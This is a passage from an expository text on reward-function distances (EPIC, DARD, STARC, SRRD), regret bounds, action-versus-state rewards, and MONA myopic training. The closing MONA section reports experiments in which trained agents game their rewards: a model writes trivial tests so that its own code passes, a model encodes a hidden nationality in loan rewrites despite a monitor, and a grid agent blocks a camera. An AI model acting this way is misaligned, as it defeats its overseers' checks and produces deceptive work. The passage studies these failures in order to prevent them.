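This is a practical problem for learned rewards, because a model that has seen only real moves may give almost any number for an impossible one. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their distance, *DARD* (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a model of the environment:

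C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The remaining steps are the same as in EPIC. DARD also removes shaping and scaling, but it uses the dynamics.

For a task in which an agent had to reach a goal among bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equalled a shaped version of the true one on possible moves and was random noise on all others. Agents trained on it did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. In a second task, with a robot arm, they learned one reward by regression and another from preferences. Agents trained on the regression reward had a return of 82, compared with 33 for the preference reward, yet the preference reward was closer to the true one under EPIC (0.165 against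 0.182). The regression reward was closer under DARD (0.050 against 0.064), but only slightly, given the large difference in return.

DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes very short steps and the reward is its distance to a goal. Subtracting the average reward of nearby moves then leaves mostly the noise in the learned reward.

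DARD also doesn't completely avoid impossible moves, because its last term pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′. For an ask that leaves the clerk at Desk, both successors can be Filed, so the term includes the reward for going from Filed to Filed. Wulfe and colleagues reply that such moves are at least close to real ones, and that the learned rewards in their tests were not very sensitive to them.

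### STARC

EPIC and DARD do not remove S′-redistribution, although it never affects the policy order in a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), whose canonicalization must remove both S′-redistribution and shaping. Each STARC distance combines a linear canonicalization of this kind with a measure of size and a measure of distance. It is 0 exactly when two rewards have the same policy order.

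The easiest canonicalization to compute is *value-adjusted levelling*. Choose any policy π, find its value function V under the reward R, and set

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states that can follow s and a. Averaging removes redistribution, and using V as a potential removes shaping. The result is the advantage of each action over π.

For the desk example, let π be the policy of always skipping. Under R_ask this policy is worth nothing in either state, so levelling leaves R_ask at 1 for asking at Desk and 0 elsewhere. Under R_desk, V is 4/3 at Desk and 2/3 at Filed. Asking at Desk then levels to

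1 − 4/3 + 0.5 × (½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3) = 1/6,

and everything else to 0. R_file has the same V but pays only ½ on average for asking, so asking levels to −1/3.

Normalizing divides each levelled reward by the square root of its summed squares. This makes R_ask and R_desk identical, and makes R_file their negative. Half the plain distance from the normalized R_ask is then 0 for R_desk and 1 for R_file.

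R_even levels to 1 for asking in each state. If we draw the levelled rewards as arrows, R_ask points along one axis and R_even points halfway between two axes, at an angle of 45°. The halved distance equals the sine of half the angle, which is 0.383 here. (The EPIC distance is also the sine of half an angle, because ρ is the cosine of the angle between the canonicalized rewards.)

Other canonicalizations give somewhat different distances. Skalse and Abate, for instance, use the member of the class with the smallest sum of squares, which puts R_even at 0.344 from R_ask and leaves R_desk at 0 and R_file at 1.

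### Why EPIC and STARC disagree

R_desk is R_ask after the scaling, shaping and redistribution described in an earlier section. EPIC removes the effects of scaling and shaping, so the distance of 0.577 between the two rewards comes entirely from the redistribution. Whether EPIC is wrong to count redistribution as a difference depends on how certain we are about the dynamics.

If asking always led to Filed and skipping left the clerk at Desk, skipping would be the better choice under R_desk, and the STARC distance between R_desk and R_ask would rise from 0 to 1. The EPIC distance would still be 0.577, because a single EPIC distance applies to all dynamics.

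Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a small grid with a cliff. Two of their rewards have the same best policy if every move succeeds. But if the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which indicates a difference that a test without slipping would miss.

If a reward will be used only in one known environment, STARC gives the better answer. R_ask and R_desk rank policies the same way there, so a distance of 0.577 between them is misleading.

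### Bounds on regret

A distance is most useful if it puts an upper bound on the harm from optimizing the wrong reward. This harm can be measured as *regret*, the expected return an agent loses, under the true reward, by following one policy instead of a better one.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A, its regret under R_A is at most

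16K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the entries in R_A. The number K describes coverage: at any time step, no move may be more than K times as likely under the two best policies as in the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage of the desk example, K is 8 and the factor in front of ‖R_A‖ × D is 256, so D has to be very small before the bound excludes anything.

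Skalse and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee, which covers all pairs of policies and measures regret against the range of possible returns. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under R₁ and R₂. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂).

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies meeting the same condition, the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂). Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, and completeness means that a loss is always possible when the distance is large. A further condition covers rewards under which all policies tie. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

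The last column of this table shows the most a clerk can lose under R_ask by switching to a policy that scores higher under another reward. The loss is given as a share of R_ask's range of 1.6. R_uneven gives a reward of 1 for asking at Desk and 3 for asking at Filed.

| Reward | EPIC distance from R_ask | STARC distance from R_ask | Largest loss under R_ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_desk | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
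| R_even | 0.408 | 0.383 | 42% |
| R_uneven | 0.625 | 0.585 | 100% |
| R_file | 0.758 | 1 | 100% |

Under R_even, for example, a policy that asks only at Filed returns 0.67, and so does one that asks occasionally at Desk and never at Filed. Switching from the second policy to the first is therefore acceptable under R_even but loses 0.67 under R_ask. The STARC distance tracks the loss but doesn't equal it, since R_uneven and R_file can cause the same loss at different distances. The EPIC distance puts R_even closer to R_ask than R_desk is, although R_desk should be the closer one in this environment.

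Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. If w is the largest loss as a share of the range, then completeness of the first distance gives L₁d₁ ≤ w, and soundness of the second gives w ≤ U₂d₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument works in the other direction. They conclude that STARC essentially settles how to measure the distance between rewards. That seems right for one fixed environment and this definition of regret, but the constants depend on the environment and may be large.

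### The case against EPIC and DARD

EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Let X give a reward of 1 when an ask leads to Filed and −1 when it leaves the clerk at Desk. These outcomes are equally likely, so X never affects expected return. The rewards X + 0.01 × R_ask and X − 0.01 × R_ask therefore rank policies in opposite orders, and their STARC distance is 1. But the X term is much larger than the R_ask term in both reward tables, so their EPIC distance is only 0.007.

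The EPIC regret bound still holds for this pair, because the clerk can lose at most 0.016, which is small compared with reward entries of about 1. Skalse and colleagues object that 0.016 is all the clerk could have earned. The objection is persuasive, since a reward's entries can be very large without affecting what the agent can achieve.

A defender of EPIC can answer that X cancels out only if asking leads to Filed exactly half the time. If the true probability is 0.6, X is worth 0.2 per ask, and both rewards favour asking. Someone who is unsure of the dynamics has good reason to treat the two rewards as nearly the same.

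This defence doesn't cover every case. Let one reward pay 1 for an ask that leaves the clerk at Desk and 0.1 for an ask that leads to Filed, and let another swap the two numbers. Whatever the dynamics, both pay a positive average amount for asking at Desk and nothing for anything else, so they always rank policies the same way. Their EPIC distance is 0.74. (This doesn't conflict with the theorem that only shaping is always safe, which concerns additions that are safe for every base reward.)

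Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argued that no distance can give one in arbitrary environments. If an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, and the reward ignores actions, then all policies have the same return, so regret is zero however different the rewards are. STARC avoids this problem by using a separate distance for each environment.

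EPIC's main advantage is therefore that it needs no knowledge of the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues don't consider their own method's dependence on the dynamics a serious limitation, because levelling requires only samples from the environment, which one can take from wherever the agent will be deployed. That works if the deployment environment already exists and someone can sample from it.

Their objections to DARD are more technical. Its last term depends on s and s′ together, which no shaping term can do, so the canonicalized reward may not have the same policy order as the original. Applying the canonicalization twice can give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound, and DARD is not complete in every environment. In one counterexample, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle and two rewards differ only on impossible moves. All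 policies tie under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is positive. The best argument for DARD is its record with learned rewards, which is what Wulfe and colleagues designed it for.

### How well the distances predicted regret

In 2023, Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they computed the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward, then checked how closely each measure correlated with that regret.

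| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain distance between tables | 0.304 |
| Plain distance after normalizing | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with levelling | 0.856 |

All the measures in this table use squared differences. With absolute differences, the correlation for STARC rose to 0.873. Correlations across all the normalized STARC distances in the experiment ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, so distances that agree up to constant factors can still perform quite differently in practice.

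The choice of norm mattered about as much as the choice of canonicalization. One variant of DARD measured distance with absolute differences, weighted by how likely each move is. It reached 0.861, slightly more than the STARC distance in the table. The best measure, at 0.876, used the same weighting and removed shaping but not redistribution. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighting has a similar effect to removing redistribution, because it ignores impossible moves and gives little weight to unlikely ones.

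The STARC paper also tests the method on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where the distance has to be estimated from samples. It doesn't halve the distances here, so they range from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward came out at about 0.9 instead of 0, and the negative of the true reward came out at 1.7 instead of 2. The five rewards were still in the expected order. The errors probably arise because the calculation adds up absolute values, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. Estimates like these can rank candidate rewards, but they are too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

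### Comparing rewards from sparse data

Often the only data are rewards for a small sample of moves. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end squares, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that the usual way of estimating EPIC fails on such sparse data. The estimate divides the sum of the observed rewards by the number of moves under full coverage, so every missing move in effect counts as a reward of 0.

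An experiment demonstrated the error with eight states and a constant reward, shaped at random 1,000 times. A perfect canonicalization gives the same result every time. With full data, the standard deviation of the EPIC estimate for one move was 0. It rose to 2.84 with a third of the moves missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their alternative, *SRRD* (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), starts with three averages like those in EPIC, but takes each one over states that actually follow one another in the data. The potentials then no longer cancel, because the averages involve different sets of states. Four more terms repair this:

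C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)].

Here S₁ follows s′, S₂ follows s, S₃ is any starting state in the sample, S₄ follows S₃, S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. Only the last two terms pair states that may not follow each other, and the sample usually contains at least some of those transitions. The final step computes the Pearson distance, as in EPIC. SRRD removes differences due to shaping and scaling, but not those due to redistribution.

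Nyanhongo and colleagues give an upper bound on the shaping that each method can leave behind, relative to the size of the reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bound is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These bounds assume that hardly any of the moves between consecutive states are missing. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error in any particular case, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the bounds.

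The main experiment tested how well each distance could identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards with known origins. It covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward, and more accurate than DARD, also significantly, in 24. The gains varied widely. With one kind of learned reward in a drone combat simulation, accuracy was 78% for SRRD, 65% for DARD and 64% for EPIC, but on the hospital records SRRD was never more than about three points ahead of EPIC.

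They left STARC out of the comparison because, they argue, computing a value function can take nearly as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid. But levelling works with any fixed policy, including one whose values are easy to estimate, so it may take less work than this suggests.

### Small errors on the data, large regret

Most reward learning minimizes a simpler quantity, the average error on a set of training data. Skalse and colleagues note that a low error, even on separate test data, guarantees accuracy only for data of the same kind. An agent that optimizes the learned reward changes which moves occur, and may reach situations where that reward is wrong.

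The desk example shows how large the gap between average error and regret can be. Suppose the true reward is R_file and the data come from a clerk who asks on one visit to Desk in 1,000. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 3 for every ask at Desk, where the true reward is 1 or 0. About one step in 2,000 is an ask, and the error on those steps averages 2.5, so the average error over all steps is only 0.00125. But always asking is the best policy under the learned reward, at 4.8 against 1.33 for never asking, and the worst policy under R_file. If the clerk asks even less often, the average error shrinks towards zero while the regret stays the same.

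The coverage constant K in the EPIC regret bound reflects this danger. At the first step, a clerk who always asks makes some moves 2,000 times as often as they occur in these data, so K is at least 2,000 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

A distance can also mislead when it is computed on the wrong data. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to show this in their maze. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than the reward at the real goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on moves from a randomly acting agent, smaller than for any of the four learned rewards. It was 0.00005 on moves from an expert. Yet agents trained on Mirage had a return of −30, about as bad as those trained on the worst learned reward.

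When Gleave and colleagues mixed expert and random behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397. The expert's moves took the agent around the wall and the random ones took it off the direct path, so the agent reached the remote spot often enough to expose the error. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of all plausible moves, but note that no method that treats the reward as a black box can detect errors on moves absent from the test.

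## Scoring actions and scoring states that record them

R_ask rewards the clerk for an action, whatever follows. A reward on states can only pay for where the clerk is. A short argument concludes that this difference is only notation:

1. One can rewrite any score for actions as a reward on states that record the action.
2. The rewrite gives every trajectory the same return.
3. Rewards that give every trajectory the same return are one objective.
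4. So scoring actions and scoring states are two notations for the same thing.

The argument is nearly right when the agent has a positive discount factor, the environment is fixed and the record is accurate. But some criteria from earlier sections still count a reward and its rewrite as different objectives, and the argument also depends on changing what counts as a state.

### Building the rewrite

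Suppose we add a flag to every state in the desk example. The flag is set if the last step was an ask at Desk and unset otherwise. The clerk starts at Desk with the flag unset. A state together with a record like this is an *augmented state*, and this example has four. R_record gives a reward of 2 for each step that begins in a state whose flag is set, whatever the clerk does on that step.

R_ask gives a reward of 1 on the step of the ask. R_record gives 2 one step later, which a discount factor of 0.5 reduces to 1. If every ask leaves the clerk at Desk, R_record gives 0, 2, 2, 2 and so on, with a discounted sum of 2. If every ask leads straight to Filed, it gives 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, with a discounted sum of 4/3. Both returns are the same as under R_ask. For another discount factor γ, the reward in R_record would be 1/γ instead of 2.

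R_ask and R_record can't be compared yet, because one is defined on two states and the other on four, and every criterion in this field compares rewards with the same domain. We therefore *lift* R_ask to the augmented states by ignoring the flag, so that it pays 1 for asking at Desk whether the flag is set or not. On every possible move, R_record is this lifted reward plus potential shaping with Φ = −2 when the flag is set and 0 when it is unset:

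| From | Action | To | R_ask, lifted | Shaping term | R_record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk, unset | ask | Desk or Filed, set | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Desk, unset | skip | Filed, unset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desk, set | ask | Desk or Filed, set | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Desk, set | skip | Filed, unset | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Filed, unset | ask or skip | Desk, unset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filed, set | ask or skip | Desk, unset | 0 | 2 | 2 |

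The same construction works for any reward r(s,a). Let each augmented state record the previous state and action, and choose

Φ = −r(previous state, previous action)/γ,

with Φ = 0 at the start, where there is no previous action. The term γΦ(s′) then cancels the reward for the present action, and −Φ(s) pays for the previous one, divided by γ. The probabilities don't appear in this calculation, so it holds however likely an ask is to lead to Filed.

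The returns match only if every reward arrives before the clerk's shift ends. If the shift ends straight after an ask, R_record never rewards that ask. A clerk with only one step would get 1 for asking under R_ask, but 0 for either action under R_record. Grześ's rule, which sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, fixes this by making the last step reward its own action as well as the previous one. But the last step then scores an action again, which the rewrite was meant to avoid. The alternative is to add a final step on which the clerk has nothing to choose.

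Recording actions can also greatly increase the number of states. R_ask needs only one flag, but a score that depends on the last m actions needs a record of all of them, which can multiply the number of states by |A|ᵐ, where |A| is the number of actions. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, study a closely related case, in which each action takes effect m steps after the agent chooses it and the augmented state lists the actions that have not yet taken effect. They prove that policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, can need a number of rounds proportional to |S||A|ᵐ, where |S| is the number of original states. With two actions and a delay of 25 steps, the longest in their experiments, each original state has about 34 million possible lists.

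### Potentials that depend on actions

The potential in this rewrite depends on an action, which ordinary potential shaping doesn't allow. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced two ways of using such potentials, which they called advice. *Look-ahead advice* adds

γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a),

where a′ is the next action. The terms telescope as usual and leave −Φ(s₀,a₀). But the agent chooses a₀, so the leftover term can change which action is best. If Φ is 2 for asking at Desk and 0 for everything else, then the optimal action values under R_ask change from 1.6 to −0.4 for asking and stay at 0.4 for skipping. The agent has to add Φ back to the action values before it chooses.

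*Look-back advice* uses the previous action instead of the next one. Jenner and colleagues derive a version of it from their analogy with physics, by letting the potential depend on the move just completed:

γΦ(present move) − Φ(previous move).

With Φ = −r/γ, this term turns R_ask into R_record. The rewrite is therefore look-back advice that cancels the present reward and gives it one step later. Like the history-dependent potentials described earlier, it needs no correction, because the previous action is already fixed when the agent chooses its next one.

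*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes another method that includes this rewrite, called generalized reward matching. It adds a bonus F at one step and subtracts it D steps later, adjusted for discounting, so the net addition at step t is Fₜ − Fₜ₋D/γᴰ. Setting F = −R_ask and D = 1 gives R_record. On the last step of an episode, the method also subtracts all bonuses still outstanding, which has the same effect as Grześ's rule.

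Look-ahead advice without the correction gives no guarantee at all. Take any extra reward F(s,a), and let −Φ(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of F from taking a in s and then following the agent's policy. The Bellman equation for F then gives

F(s,a) = E[γΦ(S′,A′)] − Φ(s,a).

So every extra reward, including a harmful one, equals look-ahead advice on average. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward R(s,a,s′) into action-dependent advice. According to Forbes and colleagues, Paniz Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this method preserves the best choice for the first action of a trajectory but may not preserve it for later actions.

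Some action-dependent bonuses are still safe in a particular task, such as the earlier bonus of 0.5 for skipping at Desk under R_ask. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to build a method that adjusts a bonus only if it would change which actions are optimal, and only by enough to prevent that change. The method would keep the bonus of 0.5 but reduce a bonus of 2 to slightly under 1.2, the amount by which asking beats skipping.

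This allows bonuses that potential shaping can't provide, but the exact correction requires the optimal values, so in practice the method uses the agent's own estimates of them. Forbes and colleagues tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. The new method did better than training with the uncorrected exploration bonus, while three earlier methods for making bonuses safe did not.

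### Where the two rewards agree

Since R_record is a shaped version of R_ask on every possible move, most of the verdicts follow from results in earlier sections.

| Criterion | Do R_ask (lifted) and R_record agree? |
|---|---|
| Returns of trajectories from the start | Yes |
| Policy order | Yes |
| Optimal policies | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies | Yes |
| STARC distance | Yes, it is 0 |
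| Action values (Q) | No, they differ by 2 when the flag is set |
| Comparisons of trajectory fragments | No |
| EPIC distance | No, it is 0.707 |
| Same optimal policies under all dynamics | No |
| Optimal actions with a discount factor of 0 | No |

The first five rows are probably enough to treat the two rewards as one objective when training a clerk in this office or inferring the clerk's reward from behaviour. This holds even for policies that depend on the flag, because both rewards give the same return on every trajectory.

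Action values differ because, in a state with the flag set, the reward for the last question is still to come under R_record. If the clerk always asks, Desk is worth 1.6 under R_ask whether or not the flag is set, but 3.6 under R_record when it is set. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that if rewards can't depend on the next state, S′-redistribution is impossible and the action values determine the reward completely. Neither reward here depends on the next state, so they could have the same action values only if they were identical.

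A judge who compares fragments of trajectories can also tell the two rewards apart. With β = 1, the judge prefers a single ask to an empty fragment 73% of the time under R_ask, as before. Under R_record, the judge prefers it 50% of the time if the flag starts unset, because the reward hasn't arrived yet. If the fragment is instead a single skip at Desk with the flag set, the judge prefers it to an empty fragment 50% of the time under R_ask and 88% under R_record. The two rewards also express different goals by the standard of Bowling and colleagues, which ranks histories of any length.

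The argument's premise, that reward functions with equal returns are the same objective, is therefore true for criteria that consider only whole runs from the start, but false for criteria that consider parts of runs.

The EPIC distance is positive for another reason. Only 10 of the 32 combinations of augmented state, action and next augmented state can happen, and in 16 of the 32 the flag is wrong, as when an ask leaves it unset. With uniform distributions, the canonicalized R_record depends only on whether the next flag is set, while the canonicalized R_ask depends on the action and the two places but not on either flag. The two have a correlation of 0 over all 32 combinations, so EPIC puts R_ask as far from its rewrite, R_record, as from an unrelated reward.

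Computing the correlation over only the ten possible moves reduces the distance to 0.366, but not to 0, because the canonicalization still averages over impossible moves. Jenner and colleagues criticize EPIC for this and propose a canonicalization that uses only moves the environment allows. From each shaping class, they choose the one reward that is *divergence-free*. In the simplest case, the rewards on all the moves out of each state add up to γ times the rewards on all the moves into it. This reward also has the smallest sum of squares in its class. On possible moves, R_ask and R_record are in the same shaping class, so both are canonicalized to the same reward, and the distance between the results is 0 under any metric.

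### A record and a delay

The rewrite combines two changes, which we can separate with a third reward, R_arrive. It gives 1 for each step that *ends* in a state whose flag is set. While the flag is accurate, R_arrive gives the same reward as R_ask on every step. R_record gives twice the reward of R_arrive, one step later.

| Change | Criteria on which it causes a difference |
|---|---|
| Paying for the flag instead of the ask (R_ask to R_arrive) | EPIC distance; optimal policies under all dynamics |
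| Paying one step later (R_arrive to R_record) | Action values; comparisons of fragments; zero discount |

R_arrive and R_record differ by potential shaping on every move, including impossible ones, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. The argument that state scores are only notation therefore works better if rewards can depend on the state where a step ends. If the reward is on the state where a step begins, some delay is unavoidable.

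Paying for the flag has consequences only if the flag can be wrong. If it were set by skipping instead of asking, R_record would pay for skipping while R_ask still paid for asking. The criterion of agreement under all dynamics includes environments like this. If we consider only environments with an accurate flag, the two rewards agree in all of them, whatever the chance that asking leads to Filed. (A later section covers agents that can falsify the record.)

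The delay makes the rewrite sensitive to the discount factor. Suppose R_record still gives a reward of 2 but the clerk's discount factor is γ′ instead of 0.5. Every ask is then worth 2γ′ at the time of asking, so each policy's return under R_record is 2γ′ times its return under R_ask. The policy order stays the same for every positive γ′ because the residue from the wrong discount factor is proportional to R_ask. This is unusual, since shaping with the wrong discount factor can leave a residue that changes which action is best.

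The change of scale still affects a maximum-entropy clerk. With γ′ = 0.9, the clerk would act under R_record as if R_ask were 1.8 times as large, so it would ask more often.

At γ′ = 0, the scale factor is 0 and R_ask and R_record no longer agree. The clerk cares only about the reward for the present step. Under R_ask, that reward is 1 for asking and 0 for skipping, so asking is better. Under R_record, it is 2 for both actions if the flag is set and 0 for both if it is unset, so the clerk is indifferent. Making the reward for a set flag larger wouldn't help, because a reward that depends only on the present state is the same for every action available there.

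### When the state keeps no record

In this office R_desk can replace R_ask without any flag, because asking tends to keep the clerk at Desk. Suppose instead that asking and skipping both lead to Filed half the time and otherwise leave the clerk at Desk. The clerk's choices then don't affect where the clerk goes, so any reward on Desk and Filed alone gives every policy the same return. But asking still earns a higher return than skipping under R_ask, and no reward on the two original states can reproduce this difference. Adding the flag makes it possible because the two actions then lead to different states.

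One can therefore rewrite every action score as a reward on states only if one may add to the states. A small result known as a *toy coherence theorem* shows how much this freedom matters. It considers an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps in a deterministic environment and always knows its state. Only the final state is rewarded.

For example, suppose a clerk can stay put or move between Desk and Filed on each step, and always stays put. If the clerk starts at Desk, staying there is optimal only if Desk is worth at least as much as Filed. If the clerk starts at Filed, staying there is optimal only if Filed is worth at least as much as Desk. Both conditions hold only if the two are worth the same, in which case every policy is optimal.

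The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state is the highest value among the states the agent can reach on the next step. Suppose that, at some time, two states can each lead to A or B, and the policy chooses A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. These equalities can form chains. By the theorem, a policy is optimal only for uniform values exactly when the chains connect all the final states.

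Limiting value to the final state rules out some behaviour. If rewards on single steps are allowed, any policy can be made optimal by giving the agent a reward of 1 for each step on which it follows that policy. Such rewards give a simple explanation for an agent that stays put, and also for one that repeatedly pays to go from A to B to C and back to A, the standard example of incoherent preferences.

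A sufficiently detailed record has the same effect, even though value still depends only on the final state. If the state contains the agent's whole history, we can set the value of each final state to minus the number of steps on which the agent departed from some chosen policy. Following that policy is then optimal from every state. The theorem remains true, but no two histories lead to the same augmented state, so the conflicting choices in its proof can't occur.

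A shorter record restores only part of this freedom. With the flag from the desk example, a value on the final state could favour asking on the last step, but it couldn't depend on asking at any earlier step.

The theorem is called a toy because it has no uncertainty. Its proof extends to approximately optimal policies, but it fails if the agent doesn't know its current state. Still, the theorem shows that "this agent maximizes a reward on states" can be a substantial claim or an empty one, depending on what the states contain. Any behaviour fits the claim if the states record all the agent's past actions.

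### What a larger state space adds

Adding the flag to represent R_ask also allows policies and rewards that have nothing to do with R_ask. The desk example goes from four deterministic policies to 16, and a reward r(s,a) goes from four entries to eight.

Some of the new rewards require the new policies. Suppose a reward gives 1 for asking at Desk, but only if the flag is unset. If the clerk asks and stays at Desk, the best next action is to skip, because that is the fastest way to return to Desk with the flag unset. This policy has an expected return of about 1.23, compared with 1.2 for the best policy that ignores the flag, which always asks. A reward on the original states and actions can't express this preference for questions that don't immediately follow other questions.

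Adding the flag also gives the potential four free numbers instead of two. On the original states, a shaping term can't distinguish an ask that leads to Filed from a skip that leads there. With the flag, these moves end in different states, so the shaping term can differ between them. Adding a record can therefore make two rewards shaped versions of each other when they weren't before, so the equivalence classes depend on the choice of states as well as on the rewards.

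Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe the extreme case, a deterministic environment in which rewards depend on the state and action. The state and action then determine the next state, so every shaping term can be written as a function of the state and action alone.

The essay *Utility versus Reward function* considers the extreme case of augmentation, comparing rewards that can depend on everything the agent has done and observed with utilities that depend on the whole world, including the agent's history. If the agent acts for a known, finite number of steps, each kind can replace the other. Adding up the rewards in each history gives a utility. To turn a utility into a reward, we can fix any policy and reward the agent after each step with the change in expected utility, calculated as if it will follow that policy from then on. These rewards telescope to the final utility minus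 a constant.

For endless tasks, every bounded, discounted reward has an equivalent utility, but some utilities have no equivalent reward. One such utility, adapted from the essay to the desk example, is 1 if the clerk never skips at Desk and 0 otherwise. If the policy fixed for the conversion always skips, expected utility stays at 0, so the resulting reward is 0 everywhere.

No bounded, discounted reward can rank policies the way this utility does, so a better conversion wouldn't help. Under any such reward, asking a million times before the first skip gives almost the same return as never skipping. Under the utility, skipping after a million asks is much worse than never skipping and no better than skipping at once. The rewrite between action scores and state scores avoids this problem because it starts from a discounted reward.

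One comment on the essay explains why someone might want utility to depend on history. Someone may prefer a world with happier people but still object to reaching it by killing everyone in a less happy world and replacing them. A utility on present states can't express both preferences unless the state includes how it came about. Another comment adds that the utility can depend on what actually happened, and not only on the agent's memory of it. In the desk example, R_ask depends on the ask itself, and R_record depends on a memory of it.

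### Training on immediate scores

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training agents with a discount factor of 0. This is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from a strategy that its designers wouldn't want and that requires at least two steps that work only together.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so training can reinforce an action whose only use is to set up a later exploit. MONA gives each action credit only for its own score,

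r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

For example, R_desk gives a reward of 1 for either action at Desk, so a myopic clerk is indifferent, even though asking is better in the long run. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the discounted value of the next state under the best policy, which averages 0.6 for asking and 0.4 for skipping. Adding this to the reward gives 1.6 and 1.4, the optimal action values, so the myopic clerk asks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that approval of this kind always leads to an optimal policy. If the approval uses an expert's value function instead of the optimal one, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

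The agent has to receive the approval as a score for its action, on the same step. If a designer stored the approval in a record and gave it as reward on the next step, as R_record does, an ordinary agent would have the same objective as before, but a myopic one would have no reason to seek approval. Farquhar and colleagues compare myopic and ordinary training on the same rewards, so their experiments do not test this change.

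Two of the three environments have two steps each and use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that should pass them. The reward for the tests depends only on whether they are valid and correct, not on how well they cover the problem. The reward for the code depends mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. It received high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received lower rewards, and its code did better on the separate tests. This pattern appeared across ten training runs of each method.

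In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan after seeing only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

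When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the conventionally trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The penalty for mentioning nationality made little difference. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions, and the conventionally trained model still hid the information. They suggest the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hidden coordination between steps than about how models respond to monitoring.

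The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to obstruct the camera's view with one block, so it can push both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. The myopic agent, with accurate approval, pushes in one block and stops.

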